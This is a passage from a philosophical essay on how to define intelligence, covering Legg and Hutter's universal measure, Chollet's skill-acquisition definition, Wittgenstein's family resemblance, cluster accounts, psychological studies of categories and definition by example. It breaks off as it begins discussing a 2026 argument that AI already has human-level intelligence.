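
Legg and Hutter check the formula against several cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one, fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards in which situations scores higher, because it can exploit basic patterns almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has observed so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter are unsure about humans, whose brains are specialised to process information from human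 senses. They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning programs.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that they have offered a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description, and they cannot check a sequence for every possible pattern either. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the formula as an account of what intelligence is, but it doesn't help anyone classify an actual system. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the formula is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and develops an approximation for that purpose.

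Wang objects that AIXI assumes unlimited computing power. AIXI comes close to checking every possibility and picking the best, which people do not usually regard as an intelligent way to solve a problem. Legg and Hutter hold that resource limits should be left out of the definition, because we don't normally judge something's intelligence by the resources it uses. In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) side with Wang, arguing that speed has to count because a system with correct knowledge and endless time could find the best plan by brute force. Intelligence tests usually have time limits, so Legg and Hutter's claim about ordinary practice is doubtful. They could still leave time out, as Carnap's zoologists left out whales, but they would have to show that the resulting concept is more useful.

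### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. K therefore depends on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program but has its own programming language. The same environment may need a long program on one machine and a short one on another.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist agent earns the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.5 in all three. The table gives the complexity of each environment on two reference machines, with its weight in brackets.

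| | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Complexity on machine A | Complexity on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1 | 0.5 | 2 (1/4) | 4 (1/16) |
| Second environment | 0 | 0.5 | 3 (1/8) | 2 (1/4) |
| Third environment | 0 | 0.5 | 5 (1/32) | 3 (1/8) |
| Specialist's score | | | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Generalist's score | | | 0.203 | 0.219 |

On machine A, the specialist scores 1/4, or 0.25. The generalist scores half the sum of the three weights, which is about 0.203, so the specialist is more intelligent. On machine B, with the same agents and environments, the specialist's score drops to 1/16, or 0.0625, and the generalist's rises to about 0.219.

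Legg and Hutter thought K was nearly independent of the reference machine. Any such machine can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any program. They say this length will be small for reasonable machines. But K is an exponent in their formula, so adding even a few bits changes the result a great deal. In the example, no complexity changes by more than two bits, but a two-bit change makes a weight four times larger or smaller, which is enough to reverse the ranking. A ten-bit change would alter a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

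Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how serious the problem is by proving that a suitable choice of reference machine can put AIXI near the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that gives no further reward to an agent that starts with AIXI's first action and full reward to an agent that starts with any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If the environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a related construction, they can bring any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, as close as they like to the top score.

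An agent would score higher than another on every machine, whatever the weights, if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does this when the range includes all computable environments. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards what the first does and punishes what the second does. So even ranking the simple learning program above Deep Blue depends on giving little weight to the environments that favour Deep Blue.

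Leike and Hutter describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural. The obvious remedy would be to allow only natural machines, but they know of no satisfactory way to identify them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of using the machine with the fewest internal states. This would settle which machine to use, but the number of states in a machine has no obvious connection with intelligence.

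A less extreme problem remains even with a sensible machine. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but an agent's performance in those below that level almost completely determines its score. An agent could therefore fail in nearly all complex environments and still rank high, which is strange if one thinks of intelligence as the ability to cope with complexity.

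The formula is still exact, because every agent has a definite score once someone has chosen a machine. But choosing a machine means deciding which environments matter most, and the formula doesn't specify how to do that. Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests measure had a similar gap, since someone had to choose the tests.

### Chollet's definition

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the formula would still judge an agent only by what it does. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could therefore score almost as high as AIXI by looking up its actions in a long enough table. The table would list the action AIXI would take next for every possible course of events up to some point. Nobody knows how to write such a table, because AIXI is not computable, but the table is finite and a program could follow it. Legg and Hutter would have to call that program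 extremely intelligent, although it only looks things up.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) rejects measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because developers can make a system very good at a task by building in enough knowledge or giving it enough practice, without making it able to handle anything new. We take a strong human chess player to be intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers, in which case Chollet attributes the intelligence to them.

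He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account three things:

- *Priors*: the knowledge a system has before it starts learning. A program with the rules of good chess play built in gets less credit for playing well.
- *Experience*: the amount of practice it has had at the task.
- *Generalisation difficulty*: how far the situations in which it is tested go beyond those it practised on.

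*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) expresses intelligence as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure used to acquire them. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and play ten games of an unfamiliar card game. If one then wins 60 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent and the other wins 30 per cent, the first is more intelligent as far as this task shows. This holds even if the second program catches up after ten thousand games.

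In the formal version of Chollet's definition, an intelligent system produces a *skill program* during a training phase, and an evaluation phase tests that program in new situations. For example, the system might be a procedure for training neural networks to play games, and the skill program would be the trained network. The intelligence score applies to the training procedure, because the network's skill is only a product of that procedure.

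To make comparisons with people fair, Chollet wants tests to assume only the knowledge humans are born with. He takes his list of this knowledge from a theory in developmental psychology that says infants have basic expectations about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and the geometry of space. He does not correct for innate learning strategies, since he is trying to measure them. He followed these principles in designing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with no words or learned symbols.

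Chollet and Legg and Hutter agree that Deep Blue has little or no general intelligence, but they disagree about other cases.

| System | Legg and Hutter | Chollet |
|---|---|---|
| A table that copies AIXI's actions | Almost the highest possible score | A low score, because all the skill was there from the start |
| Two programs that behave identically, one after a hundred hours of practice and the other after a million | The same score | A higher score for the one that needed less practice |
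| A fast learner that can handle only the kinds of task people face | Possibly a low score, because it fails in many simple environments | A high score on human tasks |

The last row reflects an open disagreement. Legg and Hutter want one scale for all possible agents, whereas Chollet thinks any measure has to specify a range of tasks. Human intelligence is itself specialised. People navigate well in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. Chollet therefore recommends measuring AI against people on tasks that matter to people, and he admits that the value of one range of tasks over another is "entirely subjective". His approach at least makes this choice explicit. Choosing the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula is a similar choice, but few readers would notice it. Chollet's formal version also assumes a fixed reference machine on which all the programs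 run.

Chollet's definition also has odd consequences. Imagine a mathematician who, after an injury, can no longer learn new skills but still solves hard problems with the methods she knows. Chollet's measure would rate her as much less intelligent than before, and many people would disagree. A participant in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he accepts it as a sign of intelligence.

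Chollet's definition is similarly hard to apply to a language model. Once its developers stop training it, the model looks like one of Chollet's skill programs, the product of an intelligent process. But it can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples during a conversation. Whether it is then acquiring a skill or just using one depends on where one takes the task to begin and end, so two people could apply the definition faithfully and reach different answers.

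Chollet would not be much troubled by these cases. He says that he is offering a useful guide for research towards flexible AI, not the "one true" definition, and that he does not expect broad agreement. That makes his definition an explication in Carnap's sense, and it serves this purpose well because developers can't raise the score with more training data alone. It is less useful to an employer, who may only care whether a system can do the job and not how much practice it needed.

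Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, holds that a system that cannot learn can still be intelligent, contrary to Chollet and Wang. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate more of them. The new examples pass if a chosen set of judges cannot tell them from the originals by more than a tolerance, ε. For instance, if people can hardly distinguish a program's pictures from a film studio's, the program is intelligent with respect to that studio's style, regardless of how quickly it learned the style.

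The definition is exact once someone has chosen the judges and the tolerance, but it has a simple counterexample. A program that copies whatever files it receives always passes, since no judge can distinguish a set of pictures from an identical set. It also passes for every concept, which is how Ng describes a more general intelligence. Ng could require the new examples to be original, but would then have to say how original. As it stands, the definition is exact and simple but much too broad, so precision alone does not bring a definition closer to what people want to know.

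### Scales without a cut-off

These definitions make some comparisons clearer. With Chollet's, we can say why a program that learns a game in an hour is more intelligent than one that needs a year, and with Legg and Hutter's, we can say what we mean by a wide range of environments. But we can know which of two systems is more intelligent without knowing whether either is intelligent.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score. Even an agent that acts at random scores above zero, because some environments reward it whatever it does. If the threshold for intelligence were doing better than a random agent, Legg and Hutter's simple record-keeping program would meet it. Chollet says that general intelligence is "not a binary property" and suggests that developers choose a range of tasks and a level to aim for. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also treat intelligence as continuous, and describe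 ChatGPT as "somewhat intelligent". Ng lets the evaluator choose the tolerance ε.

Wang is a partial exception. He distinguishes systems that adapt, which have some intelligence, from those that do not, such as conventional programs, which have none. Among systems that adapt, he too thinks intelligence is a matter of degree. His criterion therefore includes very simple learners along with humans, and it does not determine how much adaptation would amount to human-level or general intelligence.

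Carnap might not have seen the lack of a cut-off as a defect. He thought science often advanced by moving from a concept like "warm" to a comparison like "warmer than", and then to a temperature in degrees. A thermometer doesn't show where "warm" begins, but doctors can still choose a temperature to count as a fever because they know how body temperature relates to illness. To choose a point at which a system becomes "intelligent" or "generally intelligent", people would need similar knowledge of what changes at that point, and neither Legg and Hutter's formula nor Chollet's definition provides it.

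## Intelligence as a family-resemblance concept

Definitions like Legg and Hutter's have no cut-off, which is a defect only if people need a boundary before they can use a concept. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that many concepts have no boundary and that we use them without trouble.

### Games and blurred edges

The argument takes up seven short remarks, numbered 65 to 71. An imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has discussed language at length without saying what all language has in common. Wittgenstein answers that no single feature is common to everything we call "language". These things are related to each other in many different ways, and we use one word for them because of these relations.

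Wittgenstein tells his readers not to assume that games must share a feature because they share a name: "don't think, but look!" Card games have much in common with board games, but some of those similarities are missing from ball games. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it can't win or lose. He calls these overlapping similarities *family resemblances*, because relatives may resemble each other in build, gait, temperament or eye colour without all sharing any one of these. He also compares a concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres, though none runs its whole length.

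*Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (Amanpour and Ghojogh, 2026) gives a simple example of family resemblance. One thing has features a and b, a second has b and c, and a third has c and d. The first and third share no features, but each shares one with the second.

Wittgenstein says that nobody has drawn a boundary around "game", and that this never bothered anyone who used the word. We can draw one for a special purpose, just as someone might define a pace as exactly 75 centimetres, but people could already measure a field in paces without that definition. The logician Gottlob Frege had compared a concept to an area and said that an area with vague boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein replies by imagining two people in a city square. One points and says, "Stand roughly there," and the other can do so, although neither has an exact boundary in mind.

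The example works because nothing important depends on the exact spot. If the police fined people for standing in the wrong place, they would have to paint a line. Wittgenstein could accept that line, since it would be a boundary drawn for a special purpose.

A few remarks later, he imagines someone trying to draw a sharp picture that corresponds to a blurred one. Several sharp rectangles could correspond to the same blurred rectangle, and if the colours ran together completely, a circle or a heart would match it equally well. Legg and Hutter's definition and Chollet's are like two sharp drawings of the same blurred picture.

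### Gaut's cluster account

To sort new cases, we need to know which resemblances count and how many are enough. Philosophers of art have tried to make this precise. In 1956 Morris Weitz argued that works of art have no common property, only bundles of properties, most of which are usually present. Berys Gaut later developed this idea into a *cluster account*. As Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, set it out, the account requires a list of criteria that meets four conditions:

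1. Anything that meets all the criteria falls under the concept.
2. Some smaller sets of criteria are also sufficient, although it may be unclear exactly which.
3. No single criterion is necessary.
4. Anything that falls under the concept meets at least some of the criteria.

Gaut lists ten criteria for art, including beauty, emotional expression, intellectual challenge, a high degree of skill and the intention to make art. Ancient Egyptian art is not intellectually challenging, and its makers did not intend to make art, but Gaut counts it as art because it meets other criteria, such as beauty, expressiveness and skill. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* arguably isn't beautiful, but it also meets other criteria. An ugly painting would refute the theory that all art is beautiful, but not Gaut's account. He allows one exception to the third condition, because he thinks every work of art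 must be the product of an action.

Longworth and Scarantino add that a cluster account explains why rival definitions of art can all seem attractive, since each picks out some of the properties that matter. The same may be true of intelligence. The Open University's introductory course *Machines, minds and computers* warns against defining intelligence by a few key abilities. A definition that requires abstract reasoning overlooks people who are quick at solving practical problems, and one that requires language makes a tongue-tied mathematical genius seem less intelligent than a smooth-talking politician. A cluster account can count all of these people as intelligent.

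### Five criteria for intelligence

Suppose something is intelligent if it meets at least four of these five criteria: learning, reasoning, flexible problem solving, language and the pursuit of goals. The Open University course quotes a definition that includes the first four, and goals are central to Legg and Hutter's.

This rule satisfies Gaut's four conditions. There are 32 combinations of the five criteria that a thing can meet, including none of them, and the rule accepts the six that contain at least four criteria. The philosopher Renford Bambrough used the same numbers to explain family resemblance. *Wittgenstein and Family Concepts* (Al Zoubi, 2016) reproduces his diagram, in which each of five objects has four out of five features and each lacks a different one. No feature is common to all five objects, but it would be natural to give them the same name.

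By this rule, a man who loses his language after a stroke is still intelligent if he keeps the other four abilities, and so is the injured mathematician who can no longer learn new skills. The bundle of job programs that meets OpenAI's definition of AGI is not intelligent, because it cannot learn or deal flexibly with a new kind of problem.

The table applies the rule to five cases. The AI agent is a language model that can use other software and work through a task in many steps.

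| | Learning | Reasoning | Flexible problem solving | Language | Goal pursuit | Criteria met | Intelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Octopus | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | 3 or 4 | Disputed |
| Pocket calculator | No | Disputed | No | No | No | 0 or 1 | No |
| Chess engine | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | 0 to 3 | No |
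| Current AI agent | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | 2 to 5 | Disputed |

We can classify the calculator and the chess engine without settling any of the disputed entries. People may disagree about whether a chess engine reasons or merely calculates when it compares possible moves, but even if we grant that it reasons, learns and pursues the goal of checkmate, it meets only three criteria. The octopus's classification depends only on whether it reasons. It can learn to open a jar to get at a crab, but people disagree about whether it reasons its way to the solution or finds it by trial and error.

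The AI agent has three disputed entries. Its developers trained it on a huge amount of text, and it can pick up a new pattern during a conversation, but it may keep nothing afterwards. It can write a proof, which some people call reasoning and others an imitation of it. If one approach to a task fails, it can try another, but a user usually gave it the task. The agent qualifies if at least two of these entries are settled as "yes", which is true of four of the eight possible combinations. Anyone who agrees with Emily Bender that people attach meaning to words in a way that machines do not might mark language as disputed too.

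The rule has therefore moved much of the argument from the word "intelligence" to words like "learning" and "reasoning". This is still some progress, because two people who disagree about the agent can find out which entries they disagree about and may discover that some of their disagreements don't affect the verdict.

Requiring four criteria, rather than three or five, also affects what counts as intelligent. If three were enough, the octopus would qualify whether or not it reasons, and even the chess engine would qualify if all its disputed entries became "yes". If all five were necessary, the man who lost his language would not qualify. Amanpour and Ghojogh had a similar problem when they turned family resemblance into a method for sorting data. Their program links two points if they are similar enough, and treats each connected chain as a group. On points arranged in two spirals, it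 found six groups when the similarity threshold was 0.70 and two when it was 0.60. They could tell that two was correct because they already knew how many spirals there were, but nobody has a known answer like this for intelligence.

According to Fokt (2014), in *The Cluster Account of Art*, Gaut thinks that no fixed number of criteria is enough to make something art and that nobody can reliably weight them, so we have to judge whether each combination is sufficient. For example, a philosophy paper can be complex, original and intellectually challenging without being a work of art. Fokt objects that ten criteria give 1,024 combinations to inspect, and each additional criterion doubles the number.

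Five criteria give only 32 combinations, few enough to inspect, but people will not always agree about the results. For instance, Wang and Chollet would reject any combination without learning, and Ng would not. Longworth and Scarantino's version of the account can accommodate Wang and Chollet's view because it drops Gaut's third condition and allows one criterion to belong to every sufficient combination. The rule might then be "learning and at least three of the others", which would exclude the injured mathematician.

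### What psychologists found

Wittgenstein told his readers to look, and psychologists eventually did so systematically. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied twenty items from each of six everyday categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. People in earlier research had rated how well each item fitted their idea of its category. Chairs were rated the most typical furniture on the list and telephones the least.

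Rosch and Mervis gave each of 400 psychology students six items, one from each category, and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Twenty students described each item. Two judges then removed obviously false attributes and added those that an item obviously had but students had listed only for other items.

Each attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' scores. If ten pieces of furniture had legs, legs would add ten points to a chair's score. The family-resemblance scores correlated strongly with the earlier ratings, so the most typical items tended to be those that shared most with the rest of their category. In four of the six categories, only one attribute applied to all twenty items, and in the other two none did. Some of these shared attributes could not have defined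 their category anyway, because they also apply to things outside it, as "you eat it" applies to bread as well as to every fruit.

People have prior experience with ordinary categories, so Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings. People learned a string more easily, and later recognised it faster, if it shared more letters with other strings in its category.

Rosch and Mervis's experiment with everyday categories recorded the attributes that people could think of in ninety seconds, so it could not reveal a feature that all furniture shares but nobody thinks to mention. Rosch and Mervis admitted that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent defining attributes for a category.

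In 1979 Ulric Neisser applied Rosch's work to intelligence. He argued that "intelligent person" is a concept organised around an imagined ideal example, and that we call people intelligent to the extent that they resemble it. Many features contribute to the resemblance and none is decisive, so two very intelligent people can have little in common. Neisser thought it a mistake to look for a single quality in people that makes them intelligent, just as it would be to look for one in chairs that makes them chairs.

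Sternberg and three colleagues tested this kind of view in 1981. They asked people in a railway station, a supermarket and a university library to list behaviours typical of intelligent and unintelligent people. Laypeople and psychologists who studied intelligence then rated the behaviours. The laypeople's ratings of an ideally intelligent person fell into three groups: practical problem solving, verbal ability and social competence. The experts' ratings fell into verbal intelligence, problem solving and practical intelligence. Social competence included admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments, which few AI researchers would put in a definition of intelligence.

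These results fit a cluster account, but they describe a particular group of Americans. Sternberg and Kaufman note that many cultures don't share the Western emphasis on mental speed, and that the Confucian tradition associates intelligence with benevolence and doing what is right. The studies were also about intelligent *people*. When we ask whether a person is intelligent, we usually assume they can learn and speak, and want to know how they compare with others. We can't assume an octopus or a computer program has those abilities.

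In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman weakened the argument from typicality by showing that people rate some examples of a category as better than others even when the category has an exact definition. They asked people to rate examples of categories such as "even number" and "odd number" from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). As an even number, 4 received an average rating of 1.1 and 106 received 3.9. Participants still rated some examples as better than others after agreeing that a number is either even or not.

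Even if people think a physicist is a better example of intelligence than a plumber, intelligence may still have an exact definition. Rosch and Mervis allowed for this, saying their principle should hold whether or not a category has features common to all its members. Neisser therefore needed a further argument to get from typicality to the claim that intelligence has no definition.

Evidence from unclear cases is more useful. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories*, asked people whether items belonged to a category, then asked them again in a later session. On unclear cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, participants disagreed with each other and often changed their answers. People who know what an even number is do not change their minds about whether 106 is one. Unstable answers don't prove that a category lacks a definition, because people may not know the definition,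 as when someone thinks a whale is a fish. But it is hard to imagine a discovery about bookends that would settle whether they are furniture.

### Which resemblances count

An obvious objection to family resemblance is that everything resembles everything else in some respect, so if any resemblance were enough, everything would count as intelligent. Longworth and Scarantino quote Noël Carroll's remark that an alien carburettor would resemble Rodin's *Gates of Hell*, at least in being a material object. Similarly, a calculator resembles a mathematician in getting sums right.

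Some of Wittgenstein's defenders reply that only relevant resemblances count, but Al Zoubi doubts that this is enough. Winning and losing are relevant to whether something is a game, but wars and competitions for jobs also have winners and losers. A cluster account handles these cases better, because on that account one resemblance is rarely enough to make something a game. Wars meet one criterion for games but may not meet enough of the others.

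We still have to explain why each criterion is on the list. Aaron Meskin showed that Gaut's conditions do not exclude irrelevant criteria. If we add "made on a Thursday" to the ten criteria for art, all eleven are still jointly sufficient, some smaller sets are still sufficient, and the new criterion is not necessary. Longworth and Scarantino solve this by requiring each criterion to belong to at least one sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. "Made on a Thursday" does not meet this requirement, because removing it from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set.

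Their solution works only if we can already tell which sets are sufficient, and we can't find that out by counting criteria. If someone adds an irrelevant criterion, such as "made on a Thursday", to the five criteria for intelligence and keeps the threshold at four, any octopus that hatched on a Thursday passes without reasoning.

Al Zoubi describes another reply, that people's needs determine which resemblances matter. Bambrough imagined islanders who have no words for species of tree but classify trees as boat-building trees or house-building trees. A botanist sees a mixed plantation where the islanders see trees of one kind, and neither is mistaken. Similarly, a company looking for a translator may care about language and problem solving, while a zoologist comparing animals may ignore language. Their lists of relevant abilities can differ without either being wrong, and a verdict based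 on one list does not refute a verdict based on the other.

Lists of criteria also change over time. According to the Open University course, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated the core of human intellectual endeavour". Few people would now list chess as a criterion for intelligence. Fokt raises a similar problem for art. Duccio's *Maestà*, a medieval altarpiece, seems original because it made the Virgin look more human, but a modern painter would have to do far more. Fokt argues that if critics use a different list for each period, a theory of art also has to explain who decides what is on the list.

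### A hidden common feature

In 1965 Maurice Mandelbaum objected that Wittgenstein had considered only features that an observer can easily see. Members of a family do have their descent in common, although nobody can find it by comparing their faces. *Family resemblances and criteria* makes the related point that relatives have family resemblances because they belong to the same family, and not the other way round. Mandelbaum suggested that games might have a common purpose, such as holding the interest of players or spectators for no practical reason. Laying out cards to tell a fortune looks much like playing patience, but only patience is a game.

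Al Zoubi follows Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker in replying that Wittgenstein's comparison shows only that things with the same name need not have a common property, and that it has nothing to do with descent. This is a fair reading of Wittgenstein, but it doesn't rule out Mandelbaum's suggestion. A better reply is to test the suggestion with counterexamples. Novels also hold people's interest for no practical reason, and they aren't games, so the purpose Mandelbaum proposes isn't sufficient to make something a game, though it may be necessary.

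He had more influence on the philosophy of art, where many philosophers began trying to define art by the social and historical relations of artworks. Longworth and Scarantino say that none of the resulting definitions has succeeded, and they take this as evidence, though not proof, that art has no traditional definition. *clusters without cluster concepts* (2022), a philosopher's blog post, says that philosophers often turn to cluster concepts when their definitions fail, and argues that this is a mistake.

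The best candidate for a hidden feature of intelligence is the *general factor*, a statistical measure of the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. According to Simply Psychology's *Intelligence In Psychology*, researchers largely accept that the factor exists but disagree about what it is. If they found that it measured a single property of the brain, Neisser would have been too quick to dismiss an inner quality. But the general factor describes differences between people, so it does not show that everything intelligent has some feature that everything else lacks. An octopus or a computer program might have the abilities without that property of the human brain.

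### Is "at least four of five" an exact definition?

The last objection is that a cluster account is a definition after all. "Meets at least four of the five criteria" is a single condition that is necessary and sufficient for being intelligent under the rule. We could also write the rule as a list of alternatives: either the thing learns, reasons, solves problems flexibly and uses language, or it has one of the four other combinations. Everything intelligent would then share the property of fitting at least one of the alternatives.

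Wittgenstein called this reply playing with words. He wrote that one might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of the fibres. Longworth and Scarantino are more willing to call the list of alternatives a definition. They point out that any definition can be stated as a necessary and sufficient condition in this trivial sense. A traditional definition must also give a single set of features that every case must have.

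Socrates would probably have rejected the list of alternatives. In the *Meno* he asks for one virtue and complains that he has received a swarm of them. According to the list, one set of abilities makes the man without language intelligent and a different set does so for the injured mathematician, but the list does not explain why both sets make someone intelligent.

The objection is nevertheless right about the rule, which is as exact as its words allow once we have fixed the list and the number. But it doesn't work against Wittgenstein, who said that we can give a concept rigid limits but that we do not use "game" in this way, or against Gaut, who leaves it partly unclear which combinations are enough. *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), Gaut's reply to his critics, maintains that art is a cluster concept and so cannot be defined. Anyone who needs a verdict on every case has to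 draw a boundary that the ordinary concept doesn't have. "At least four of five" is then an explication in Carnap's sense, and its supporters have to show that it serves their purpose better than "at least three".

### What holds a cluster together

A cluster account would be less arbitrary if its criteria went together for a reason. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, parts, and categories*, credit Rosch and Mervis with observing that attributes are unevenly distributed among objects and that some tend to occur together. For example, animals with feathers usually have wings and beaks too.

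The philosopher Richard Boyd used such patterns to explain how a category can be real without having an exact definition. In his view, many natural kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because some of them help produce the others or because an underlying mechanism produces them all. Biological species are the standard example. As Amanpour and Ghojogh explain, no single trait belongs to all members of a species and to nothing else, and hybrids blur the boundaries between species. But members of a species resemble each other because they interbreed and have common ancestors.

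On Boyd's account, "made on a Thursday" is not a criterion because nothing connects it with the other properties. The account also explains why a cluster is useful. A zoologist who finds some of a species' traits in an animal can expect to find most of the others. Mandelbaum was right to look beneath the surface, but he might find a cause of the similarities there rather than a feature that every case shares.

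Human abilities seem to form such a cluster, and there are several plausible explanations. The same brain supports them all, schools train several together, and a child who learns to speak can learn other things by asking questions. Psychologists can use the pattern without deciding which explanation is right. If a stranger plays good chess, we can safely assume that she can also hold a conversation and plan a journey.

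For this reason, Newell, Shaw and Simon's hopes for chess were understandable. But abilities that occur together in humans need not do so in machines. Programmers can build a chess engine without anything that connects those abilities in people, and it can beat every human at chess while being unable to do anything else.

These abilities might still occur together in some machines, for different reasons. Training a language model on text about almost everything may improve its writing, mathematics and planning together. But the resulting cluster of abilities could have gaps where a human's would have none. Testers therefore have to check each criterion separately, because they can't infer from an AI agent's good writing that it will learn from its mistakes, as they could with a new employee.

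A machine that met all five criteria would be intelligent under the "at least four" rule. This would be less clear under Boyd's account, because what holds a cluster of properties together is part of what makes it a kind. Dolphins have fins and a streamlined body like a shark's, but they belong with other mammals because of their ancestry. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a natural kind, as biologists think of mammals, could say that the machine has a different kind of ability that looks the same. There is no reason to make that distinction if the aim is to know what the machine can do.

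## Defining intelligence by examples

A cluster account needs a list of criteria, and people who disagree about intelligence usually disagree about the list too. Someone who defines intelligence by examples doesn't need a list. They point to some things that have it and some that lack it, and rely on other people to see the difference. Socrates refused to accept examples as answers to his questions, but children learn many words from them.

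The method has three steps:

1. List *paradigm cases*, examples that nearly everyone agrees fall under the term.
2. List *contrast cases*, examples that nearly everyone agrees fall outside it.
3. Find the most natural feature that all the paradigm cases have and all the contrast cases lack, and apply the term to anything with that feature.

### When examples are enough

In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines consciousness by example. He thinks the more familiar kinds of definition fail for consciousness. We can define a rectangle by breaking the concept into simpler concepts, and a heart by its job of pumping blood. But researchers disagree about whether consciousness has simpler components and about what job it does, if any. A definition of either kind would assume an answer to a question they are still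 investigating.

His paradigm cases include seeing black text on a white page, picturing the Eiffel Tower, feeling sudden fear after a near-accident on the road, and dreaming. His contrast cases include fingernails growing and the intestine absorbing fats. Some contrast cases are mental, such as the knowledge that six times four is twenty-four, which most people have but don't experience until someone asks. He says consciousness is the feature most obvious to ordinary people that the paradigm cases have and the contrast cases lack.

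Schwitzgebel explains what it takes for such a definition to succeed:

- *Varied examples*: someone defining furniture should mention lamps as well as chairs, and should exclude near misses such as doors and sinks.
- *Undisputed examples*: he leaves out the feeling of your feet in your shoes while you are thinking about something else, because researchers disagree about whether you are conscious of it.
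- *One obvious category*: if he drew rectangles in blue pen for his eight-year-old daughter, she could in principle decide that only blue figures are rectangles. He can rely on her not to.
- *A real category*: the paradigm cases must have something important in common and not be a hodgepodge.

He adds that a definition of consciousness should leave unclear cases, such as the snail, open to later inquiry. Defining "conscious" as "sensitive to touch" would automatically make a snail conscious, while defining it as "able to report on one's own mental processes" would automatically rule the snail out.

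More than one concept can still fit the examples. If we are conscious of things we are not attending to, then "conscious" and "conscious and attending" both fit every case on Schwitzgebel's lists. He chooses the concept that assumes less, which is sensible for researchers who plan to investigate the question. But anyone who has to decide today whether the snail is conscious would need something else, such as a list of indicators of consciousness.

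### Samples of water

In the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that examples can fix what a word applies to even if nobody yet knows what the examples have in common. People used "water" for the liquid in lakes and rain long before chemists found that it is H₂O. Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes the same but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid is not water, and would not have been water even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two apart. On his view, the samples on Earth determine what the word applies to, and scientists discover what makes something the same liquid as the samples. Kripke made a similar argument about gold and fool's gold, which looks like gold but is a different substance.

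Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) draws on Putnam's idea to discuss intelligence. Something can look like a typical example of a kind but not belong to it, if it lacks the underlying nature of the things people have been using the word for. If "intelligence" works like "water", a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent person and still not be intelligent.

Schwitzgebel's method relies on a feature that ordinary people find obvious, but Putnam's samples can define a term while the feature is still unknown. That seems an advantage for defining intelligence, since nobody has found an obvious feature that everyone accepts.

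But scientists don't always find that the samples share one underlying nature. Putnam pointed out that people use "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If human intelligence and octopus intelligence turned out to work quite differently, we could say that only one of them is intelligence, or we could treat the word like "jade" and apply it to both.

We also have to know in what respect something must be the same as the samples. A glass of water is a sample of water, of liquid and of matter, and chemists knew which of these they were investigating. A person solving a puzzle is a primate, has a nervous system and can learn. A machine could learn without being a primate or having a nervous system, and the sample does not show which of these respects matters.

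### The argument that general intelligence is already here

In their February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks use examples to argue that it does. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. Philosophers were soon arguing about the comment online.

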